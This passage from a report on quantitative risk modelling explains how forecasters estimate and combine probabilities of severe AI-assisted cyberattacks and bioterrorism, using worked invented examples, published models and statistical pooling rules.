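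50 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06 severe events a year,

or one in about 17 years. Because the inputs multiply, modest help from AI at every stage adds up to a large effect. If AI raised each of the five numbers by half, the rate would rise by a factor of 7.6, to 0.46.

Errors in the inputs also multiply, so the forecaster needs a range for each input and a method for combining the ranges. The table shows an invented example.

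| Worked case (invented): input | Central value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 12.5 to 200 | 36% |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 9% |
| Chance of spreading undetected | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 9% |
| Chance of controlling shared systems | 0.1 | 0.033 to 0.3 | 23% |
| Chance that damage reaches $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.067 to 0.6 | 23% |
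| **Rate per year** | 0.06 | 0.006 to 0.6 | |

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. One draw might be 120 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.108, and the next 30 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.012. About 5% of the results lie below 0.006 and about 5% above 0.6.

If all the inputs have log-normal distributions, the forecaster can get nearly the same answer by hand, with the method used for the panel's range. The inputs' central values lie a factor of 4, 2, 2, 3 and 3 from the ends of their ranges, so the result's central value lies a factor of exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) = 10 from the ends of its range. The forecaster needs the simulation when the inputs have other distributions or depend on one another. The simulation can also correct the roughly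 one draw in a hundred in which a log-normal curve produces a probability above 1.

Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, would give a far wider range, from 0.0004 to 8.6, but five independent inputs almost never all reach the same extreme at once. A small share of very high draws pulls the average rate up to 0.16, nearly three times the median of 0.06. Averaged over all the draws, the chance of at least one severe event in five years is 35%, compared with 26% if the rate were known to be 0.06.

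The last column of the table shows where better evidence would help most. The number of attempts contributes the most uncertainty, but even a perfect count would only narrow the range to between 0.01 and 0.38, because the forecaster would still be unsure how often attackers reach shared systems and how much damage they do there.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built them in six steps: choose scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, select measures of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each factor, and combine the factors by simulation.

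*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines a scenario by its attacker, target and method, and counts 560 possible combinations. It keeps nine, favouring attacks that are realistic, common in past records and likely to become easier with AI. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states' spies.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

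The result is the expected damage per year in dollars, which is not a rate of severe events. Expected damage is $100 million a year whether there are a hundred attacks a year that cost $1 million each or a one-in-ten chance each year of a single $1 billion attack. To forecast severe events, an analyst would have to replace the damage per attack with the chance that an attack's damage exceeds the threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of average damage are likely to miss rare, extreme losses, and suggest modelling those losses separately.

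To estimate the risk without AI, the researchers relied mostly on data from before criminals used AI widely, and they had a cybersecurity expert review each model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the review involved checking the estimates.

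The researchers measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each factor, the researchers asked what its value would be if a given task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. They then ran the models at two levels of ability. The first matched the best results at the time, 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and the second assumed an AI that could solve everything in both. A forecaster using the models now has to judge where newer AI systems fall on that scale, or whether they exceed it.

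SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine used the IDEA protocol to estimate the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and steal data to demand payment. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five experts simulated with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

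They fitted beta distributions to the answers that were probabilities. A beta distribution can be heavily skewed in either direction but stays between 0 and 1, so it avoids the probabilities above 1 that a log-normal distribution sometimes produces. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to fit a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, so if a forecaster thinks 50 attempts are most likely but anything from 10 to 200 is possible, the mean is about 68.

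Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and uses that expert's estimates for every factor. An expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step probably expects it to help with others, and mixing different experts' estimates within a run would lose this correlation.

### What the nine models found

AI as of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI could already help research victims and write personal messages. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

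Estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also point out that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowers the average. In the worked case, if the central rate stayed at 0.06 but the range shrank from a factor of 10 either side to a factor of 3, the average would fall by about half, from 0.16 to 0.075.

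Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the gap grew much larger when quantities were multiplied, because two quantities that are each 70% lower have a product about one-eleventh as large. The increase in total risk that the human experts attributed to AI was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

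Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. But eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, so they may understate it by a similar amount. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say the results are not a forecast. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and deciding which to address first.

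### A model of bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) applies the same approach to a much rarer event, an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people after an attack by one person or a very small group. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with relevant education and money, the share who could do the technical work, the share who would not be stopped by practical obstacles or the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The product of the first five is the yearly probability.

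From 100,000 simulation runs, Righetti estimates a probability of 0.15% a year without further help from AI, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI passed two hypothetical capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the probability would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold in this scenario, but the probability grows only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less inclined to attack than trained specialists. Righetti also assumes that some people become more willing to try when they know that AI has improved their chances, so AI affects both capability and willingness.

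The ratio between the two scenarios is less uncertain than either probability alone. Both scenarios use the same numbers for several of the most uncertain factors, so an error in any of these numbers shifts both probabilities in the same direction. The considerable overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (range 0.1% to 3.3%). These medians are close to Righetti's, though having just studied the model may have pulled the reviewers' estimates toward it. The estimates differ more at the top of the range with AI, which is 3.3% for the reviewers and 13% for Righetti.

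### Updating a model as evidence arrives

SaferAI and Righetti each describe a chain of steps for one kind of attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to answer the broader question of whether the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks has become intolerable. The network would include what AI can do, how attackers behave and what defences are in place. Analysts would update it whenever new test results or incident reports came in.

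The proposal treats an expert's opinion as a small set of data, so forecasters can start from opinion and rely more on evidence as it accumulates. Suppose an expert puts the chance of spreading undetected at 30%, with a weight equal to ten observed attempts, which counts as three successes in ten. If investigators then study 20 real intrusions and find that ten succeeded, the new estimate is (3 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 43%. The gamma-Poisson method for incident records uses the same logic.

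Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static for fast-changing AI, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. They seem to overstate the contrast with Monte Carlo simulation, since SaferAI ran such simulations on expert judgements inside Bayesian networks. Networks can also require many estimates. For a node with ten causes, each present or absent, modellers must specify a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

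The Berkeley researchers suggest several ways to test a network when there are no disasters to compare it with. One is to give the network only the evidence available before a known event and see whether it would have predicted that event. A candidate is a 2025 espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The researchers have illustrated their method with phishing but have not yet given a numerical threshold or rate.

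### Pricing imagined disasters

These models can include only attacks that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* addresses this limit by pairing people who write disaster scenarios with underwriters, the insurance staff who estimate and price risks. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where someone can estimate its probability.

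In each round, an agency writes a detailed account of an AI-related disaster. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause, and revises earlier estimates in light of real events. The agency then combines these answers into an updated estimate of the overall risk and publishes it with the scenario. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping writers and underwriters independent, which seems wise because people who spend weeks developing a scenario may come to think it likely.

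The precedent for the proposal is the US government's terrorism exercise for insurers. One scenario describes a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and specifies the street corner, the time of the explosion and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise shows that insurers can put a cost on an attack that has never happened. It is weaker support for the part of the proposal that involves estimating likelihood, because the exercise doesn't require insurers to do that.

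Adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate, but it also makes that exact scenario less probable. The probability of an explosion on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero. Underwriters would therefore need to estimate the rate of a class of similar attacks, using the written scenario as an example. In the worked case, they might put the rate of attacks through a shared cloud provider at 0.02 a year. The total would then rise from 0.06 to 0.08 if the existing model covered none of these attacks, but only to 0.07 if it already covered half of them.

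### Steps that depend on one another

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop report is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Adding these links quickly becomes a large task as the number of inputs grows, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be linked and ten inputs have 45.

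In the worked case, the range extends only a factor of 10 either side of 0.06 because the inputs are assumed to be independent. If every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, the range would run from about 0.001 to 2.9. With perfect correlation, it would run from 0.0004 to 8.6, the same range as multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together.

SaferAI's models avoid some of this problem. Experts estimate each step assuming that the attacker has passed the previous one and has AI of a stated ability, so their estimates should already reflect the above-average skill of attackers who get that far. Taking all the factors in a simulation run from one expert also preserves some of the links between them. But the models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would presumably attempt an attack that usually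 works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions copulas, functions that tie several distributions together, as a possible remedy. Copulas give experts more numbers to estimate, and estimating them poorly could do more harm than leaving them out. A forecaster can at least run the simulation with weak and strong correlations and report both ranges.

### Missing scenarios

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of what could go wrong. SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out most combinations of attacker, target and method. Modellers can include a "leak" term for routes they have not identified, but the researchers also set this term to zero within each scenario.

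A forecaster can put that term back by dividing the modelled rate by the share of severe events that the modelled route accounts for. If that share is an estimated three-quarters in the worked case, the total rate is 0.06/0.75, or 0.08. The three-quarters is a guess, but leaving it out assumes that the modelled route accounts for every severe event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* partly defends the omission on the grounds that its forecasts look only 12 months ahead, and entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over such a short period. That defence is weaker for a five-year forecast.

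An incomplete model also doesn't give a guaranteed minimum. Its rate is too low if it omits important scenarios but too high if it overestimates the probabilities of those it includes, and both errors can occur in the same model. Attacks that do not happen today are harder to estimate because, as Murray and colleagues note, the number of attackers without AI is zero. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so someone has to propose an absolute number without historical data.

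### Attackers and defenders who adapt

A model with fixed probabilities describes one moment, but attackers and defenders both change their methods over time. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both lock and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. The researchers hold defences constant in all nine models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

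Attackers' and defenders' reactions can outweigh the original change. Suppose AI doubles attackers' chance of getting into a network in the worked case, which raises the rate from 0.06 to 0.12. If the higher profits then draw in twice as many attempts, the rate reaches 0.24. If companies respond to their losses by adding defences that halve the chance of success at two later steps, the rate returns to 0.06. A model with fixed defences and a fixed number of attempts would show only the first of these changes.

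Modellers could give each step a different probability for each month, or simulate attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Both approaches need many more inputs, and the field can't yet estimate the existing ones well. A simpler option is to keep the model static and revise it often, although the workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up with AI. Frequent revision seems adequate for a one-year forecast, but a longer forecast needs at least a few explicit assumptions about how each side will respond.

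### Asking for the total directly

All these models assume that combining many small judgements gives a better answer than making one large one. An organiser could instead describe a new AI model to experts in detail and ask them how many severe events they expect each year.

The argument for asking experts directly is that they can use everything they know, including that criminals crowd into profitable kinds of attack, easy targets run out, and governments intervene when losses mount. A product of fixed factors accounts only for what its designer included. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes part of this. Modellers who split a step into pieces have to choose particular routes and will miss others. The experts who estimate the pieces may also each picture a different mechanism, so the combined estimate may not match any coherent attack.

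Experts can also agree about every factor but still disagree about the total. In that case, they must disagree about how the factors combine or what the model leaves out. A report that gives only the calculated total omits this dispute, which is the most important one.

Narrow questions, however, are easier to think about and leave less room for misunderstanding. Two experts who give different totals may have different attacks in mind, but if they disagree about a specific step, such as the chance of spreading undetected, they can compare their reasons. A single total also doesn't show which step a new defence should target.

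Decomposition also helps when the final event is too rare to observe, because a causal model predicts the more common events that lead to it. In the worked case, the model implies about 30 successful intrusions in three years. Attackers would spread undetected in nine of them and take control of shared systems in one. If investigators found 90 intrusions, the forecaster would know the model was wrong long before the first billion-dollar attack.

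The evidence so far doesn't show which method is more accurate. In the survey on AI-enabled biological risk, the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic. This is close to Righetti's estimate of 0.15%, but his covers lone attackers and a lower death toll. Righetti also used answers from that survey to build the model, so the similarity is weak support for either method.

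It makes sense to have the same experts estimate the total before they see the model, then estimate the factors, and explain any large gap between the two results. In the worked case, the central estimates are close, at 0.04 from the panel and 0.06 from the model, but the model's range (0.006 to 0.6) is much wider than the panel's (0.01 to 0.16). The panellists may have been overconfident, or they may know of something that links the inputs and limits the total, such as a shortage of skilled criminals that forces groups to choose between many simple attacks and a few ambitious ones. The organiser should find out which before using either range.

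## Combining the estimates into one distribution

The worked case now has three usable estimates of the same rate, based on the sizes of smaller attacks, the causal model and the panel. An insurer who has to set one premium needs a single distribution that combines all three. Merging several distributions for one quantity is called pooling, and statisticians have proposed many rules for it since the 1960s. Clemen and Winkler (1999) concluded in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* that no single process is best in all circumstances. In the worked case, the usual rules give nearly the same central rate but very different probabilities that the true rate is much higher.

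### Making the estimates comparable

Pooling makes sense only if the estimates describe the same event, period, level of exposure and safeguards. All three estimates now refer to attacks that cause at least $1 billion in damage in the coming year, with AI use at its recent level and today's safeguards unchanged.

| Worked case (invented) | Median rate per year | 90% range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
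| Tail of smaller attacks | 0.133 | 0.033 to 0.53 | 40 recorded attacks and a power law |
| Causal model | 0.06 | 0.006 to 0.6 | estimates of attempts and of each step |
| Panel | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.16 | five people's general knowledge |

The tail estimate's range is slightly wider than 0.04 to 0.44, the range from uncertainty about the exponent alone, to allow for chance in the count and for the choice of curve. Each estimate has a log-normal distribution, so multiplying and dividing its median by the same factor gives the two ends of its range.

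A mismatch in definitions can look like a disagreement about the world. If AI use doubles every year, the tail estimate for next year is 0.46 instead of 0.133. Adjusting only the tail estimate for this growth would more than double the top of the pooled range, even though nobody's view of the risk had changed. Different assumptions about safeguards are easier to overlook. The incident record reflects the safeguards of the past three years, and the causal model holds defences fixed, but some panellists may have assumed that AI companies will tighten theirs, so the organiser has to ask what they assumed.

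### Averaging the distributions

The simplest rule, the linear pool, averages probabilities. Each estimate has a density *f*(λ), which shows how plausible it makes each rate, and a weight *w*. The weights add up to 1:

pooled density = *w*₁*f*₁(λ) + *w*₂*f*₂(λ) + *w*₃*f*₃(λ).

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces this rule back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. A computer can apply it by picking one of the estimates at random, drawing a rate from it, and repeating this many times.

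With equal weights, the pooled median is the rate at which the three cumulative probabilities average 50%. The chance that the rate is below 0.07 severe events a year is 22% according to the tail estimate, 54% according to the causal model and 75% according to the panel. These average 50%, so the median is about 0.07. The same method gives a 90% range from 0.010 to 0.45.

The linear pool suits a forecaster who thinks that one of the estimates is about right but can't tell which. It also carries disagreement into the result, because its variance is the average of the separate variances plus the variance of the separate means:

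σ² = Σ *w*ᵢσᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

On a logarithmic scale, disagreement between the three estimates accounts for about 18% of the pooled variance. The rest comes from uncertainty within each estimate.

The main objection to the linear pool is that it can be too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to spread forecasts out. This helps if the original forecasts are too narrow, but if they are already well calibrated, the pool will be less so. In principle, they say, it would be best to make a new forecast from all the information behind the original ones. That is rarely possible, because companies keep data confidential and experts often can't say what their intuitions are based on. In the worked case, the organiser could give the panel the list of 40 attacks and the causal model and ask for a new estimate. The panel's estimate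 might well improve, but it would no longer be separate from the others.

A logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

pooled density ∝ *f*₁(λ)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(λ)^*w*₂ × *f*₃(λ)^*w*₃.

A rate that is very unlikely under even one of the estimates gets a low density in the pooled distribution, which therefore concentrates where the estimates overlap. With equal weights, the median in the worked case is again 0.07, and the range narrows slightly, to 0.015 to 0.34.

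The advantage of the logarithmic pool is that a forecaster gets the same answer by updating each estimate on new evidence and then pooling as by pooling first and then updating. If the evidence multiplies every density by the same function *L*(λ), the pooled product also gains exactly one factor of *L*(λ), because the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian, and the literature since *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) has used this property, among others, to compare pooling rules. A linear pool with fixed weights doesn't have it. The drawback of the logarithmic pool is that any single estimate can rule out a range of rates. If one estimate gives zero probability to rates above 0.2, the pool does too, regardless of the other estimates.

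Forecasters can also average percentiles. They take the mean of the three 5th percentiles, the mean of the three medians, and so on:

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*) + *w*₃*Q*₃(*p*),

where *Q*(*p*) is the rate at percentile *p*. This is popular because it needs only the percentiles that the experts gave, with no assumption about the shape of the curve between them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined the predictions of many research teams, adopted it. In the worked case it gives a median of 0.078 and a range from 0.016 to 0.43. Averaging the logarithms of the percentiles instead gives 0.068, with a range from 0.013 to 0.37. The choice of scale makes no difference to a linear or logarithmic pool, but anyone who averages percentiles has to say which scale they used.

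### Tests of averaging percentiles

Studies comparing percentile averages with linear pools have had opposite results. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed that the average of the percentiles always has a lower variance than the linear pool. ("Quantile" is the general term for a percentile.) When they combined professional forecasters' predictions of American economic growth and inflation, the percentile average also gave better forecasts, both when the linear pool was too narrow and when it was too wide.

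*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the rules on 49 expert studies in various fields, in which the experts had also answered test questions. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the averaged percentiles in 28 studies at the 5% level and in 15 at the stricter 0.1% level. For equally weighted linear pools, it did so in two studies at the 5% level and one at the 0.1% level.

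Cooke attributes the failures to the fact that averaging percentiles produces a range only as wide as the average of the experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges are. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a rate is 0.001 to 0.01 and another's is 0.1 to 1. Averaging their percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives a 90% range of 0.01 to 0.1, even though each expert gives less than a 5% chance that the rate lies there. A linear pool would keep both experts' ranges and put little probability between them.

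The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of forecaster. Professional economists predict the same few quantities repeatedly and soon learn how wrong they were. In Cooke's 49 studies, only 26% of the 530 experts passed the accuracy test individually. People who estimate the rate of billion-dollar AI-assisted attacks have had no such feedback, so they are more like Cooke's experts.

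*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two averages and recommends choosing empirically for each application. That isn't possible for severe AI events, because there are no suitable outcomes to test the forecasts against. An equally weighted linear pool seems the safer default because it usually errs by being too wide, and a range that is too narrow would do more harm here.

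### Treating the estimates as independent measurements

None of these averages makes the forecaster much more certain than the separate estimates did. *An optimal method to combine results from different experiments* (2009) argues that this is a mistake. If two laboratories independently measure nearly the same value, the combined result should be more precise than either measurement, but averaging their probabilities does not account for their agreement.

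Bayesian updating does reward agreement. The forecaster takes one estimate as the prior and treats the others as new data, multiplying the densities at full strength instead of raising them to fractional powers. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for AI risk because they can combine expert judgement, as the prior, with the limited data that exist. For log-normal estimates, let *m*ᵢ be the logarithm of each median and *s*ᵢ the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the errors are independent,

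1/*s*² = Σ 1/*s*ᵢ²  and  *m* = *s*² Σ *m*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ².

In the worked case, the 90% ranges for the tail estimate and the panel each extend a factor of 4 either way, which gives a standard deviation of ln 4/1.645, or 0.84, on the log scale. The causal model's range extends a factor of 10 either way, which gives 1.40. For the combined distribution, 1/*s*² is 1.41 + 0.51 + 1.41 = 3.33, so *s* is 0.55. The tail estimate and the panel each get 42% of the weight, and the causal model gets 15%. The median is still 0.07, but the 90% range narrows to 0.029 to 0.17.

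| Worked case (invented): rule | Median rate | 90% range | Chance that the rate is above 0.3 | Chance of an event in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.07 | 0.010 to 0.45 | 10% | 36% |
| Average of percentiles (logarithms) | 0.07 | 0.013 to 0.37 | 8% | 35% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.07 | 0.015 to 0.34 | 6% | 35% |
| Independent measurements | 0.07 | 0.029 to 0.17 | 0.4% | 32% |

A forecaster who reports only the five-year probability could use any of these rules, since the results differ by at most four percentage points. The choice matters far more to an insurer who would go bankrupt at a rate of 0.3. The chance of that rate is 1 in 10 under the linear pool and about 1 in 240 if the three estimates are independent measurements.

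### Shared evidence

The narrow range is justified only if the three estimates' errors are independent, meaning that one estimate being too high does not make the others more likely to be too high. The errors are not independent in the worked case, because the panellists have read about many of the same attacks that went into the tail estimate, and some may also have supplied the causal model's probabilities. All three estimates would be too low if companies conceal most intrusions.

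If errors have a correlation of ρ on a logarithmic scale, an equally weighted average of the three log-medians has the variance

*s*² = (Σ*s*ᵢ² + 2ρ Σ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)/9,

where the second sum covers the three pairs. With ρ = 0, the range for the rate is 0.025 to 0.19. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.017 to 0.27, and with ρ = 1 it is 0.013 to 0.37, the same as averaging the percentiles' logarithms. Averaging percentiles thus amounts to assuming that all the sources err together.

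Adding more estimates doesn't solve the problem if they share the same evidence, as with AIRO's language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that the combined precision of such estimates has an upper limit, which tends to be very low. If equally precise sources have a correlation of ρ with each other, combining them never gives more precision than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand forecasts combined are less precise than two independent ones.

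It is less clear how dependent real experts' errors are. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true answer to each test question. They could reject independence in about half of the panels, fewer than they thought many people would expect. But they mostly found dependence in panels that had answered many test questions, so the shorter tests may have missed it. In a panel of eight experts from a European and American nuclear safety study, the average correlation was 0.55. Among five investment managers who predicted office rents in Dutch cities, it was 0.32.

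Including the correlation in the calculation doesn't always help. In the nuclear panel, Kallen and Cooke linked the experts' distributions with a copula, and the result got an accuracy score of 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for an equally weighted linear pool. But Kevin Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later found that models that include correlations between experts forecast better in studies where such correlations exist. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, report a similar general advantage, drawing on 45 studies. All these researchers could estimate the correlations from test questions, whereas a forecaster who combines a tail estimate, a causal model and a panel has to guess them.

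A wrong guess about the correlations can produce strange results. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Winkler derived a rule for the best weights when the correlations between sources are known, and found that the result was quite sensitive to them. In the worked case, a correlation of 0.8 between every pair would give the causal model a weight of −43%, so a higher estimate from the model would lower the pooled rate. That weight is correct if the correlations are exactly right, but a guess is not enough to justify it. It is more sensible to keep the weights equal and try several correlations.

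Sometimes two sources overlap completely, and then the only correct treatment is to leave one out. The tail estimate already includes the evidence from three years without a severe event, so the estimate based on those years doesn't belong in the pool as a fourth source. If the forecaster multiplied the tail estimate by exp(−3λ), the probability of three years without a severe event, they would count that evidence twice. The median would fall from 0.133 to 0.10 and the top of the range from 0.53 to 0.35, making the forecast look safer and more certain without any new evidence.

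Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analyses less obvious cases, in which experts' opinions depend on one another because the experts share some information. A forecaster can look for such cases by listing the evidence behind each estimate and marking any item that appears more than once. If the panellists say they mostly extrapolated from the 40 attacks, their estimate is based largely on the same data, and the two estimates together deserve little more weight than one.

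### What a disagreement reveals

Jackson and colleagues recommend that forecasters keep several models with different assumptions. If the models agree, confidence in the result increases, and if they disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter most. However, models that share inputs can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Disagreement between such models is still useful.

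In the worked case, the tail estimate is more than three times the panel's. To find out why, the forecaster can compare the exponents that the two estimates imply. The tail estimate uses an exponent of 1. Starting from the same 13.3 attacks a year above $10 million, the panel's rate of 0.04 would require an exponent of 1.26, because 13.3/100^1.26 is 0.04. The panellists are therefore forecasting as though large attacks become rarer faster than an exponent of 1 predicts. If the exponent were 1.26, about two of the 40 recorded attacks should have exceeded $100 million, instead of the four expected with an exponent of 1.

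The forecaster can now ask the panellists why their estimate differs from the tail estimate. They might think that the record omits many smaller attacks, which would make the tail look heavier than it is, or that banks would halt payments long before losses reached $1 billion. If they didn't consider the number of smaller attacks, the tail estimate should count for more. A forecaster who pools the two estimates without asking could miss a reason to give one of them more weight.

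Disagreement about the level of risk doesn't always affect the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for annual damage but rank possible countermeasures in the same order. A regulator who only needs to know which defence to fund first could act on the ranking, but an insurer setting a premium needs the damage figure itself.

### Choosing the weights

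A forecaster with a long record of past forecasts could calculate which weights would have worked best. But *Forecast combinations* reports that simple averages often outperform such weights in practice, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors, which can be larger than the gain from better weights. The review recommends simple averages when there is little historical data.

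*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) reports that weighting a panel's experts by their performance on test questions improved point forecasts by 65% compared with an equal-weight combination of their medians. A power law or a causal model can't be scored on such questions in the same way, so it is reasonable to use performance weights, if at all, only to form the panel's estimate, and then to weight the panel, the tail estimate and the causal model equally. Forecasters can improve on equal weights later if they also use each method to predict more frequent events, such as the number of attacks costing more than $100 million next year, and score the predictions.

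Whatever weights the forecaster chooses, it is easy to test how much they matter.

| Worked case (invented): weights in the linear pool | Median rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.07 | 0.010 to 0.45 |
| Half on the tail estimate, a quarter on each of the others | 0.085 | 0.012 to 0.48 |
| Half on the causal model | 0.067 | 0.009 to 0.48 |
| Half on the panel | 0.058 | 0.010 to 0.39 |

Reasonable changes in the weights move the median by less than 25%. Leaving out an estimate moves it more, to 0.10 without the panel and to 0.047 without the tail estimate. Choosing which methods to include therefore deserves more attention than setting the exact weights, and the forecaster should make that choice before seeing the results.

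### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every pooled estimate assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. A risk report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its own argument holds. The full probability is

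P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, to the reader's probability of disaster. That is about 100,000 times the report's estimate, so almost all of the reader's probability comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

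A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

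Researchers later found a gap in that argument, when the collider had already been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could not have observed any other outcome. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the gap had not hidden a danger, but nobody could have known that in advance.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, but a reported probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For larger probabilities the correction is minor. The same pair of 1% assumptions would raise Righetti's 0.15% yearly probability of a bioterrorist epidemic only to 0.16%. If a causal model found, say, a one-in-a-million yearly chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, the correction would make up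 most of the corrected estimate.

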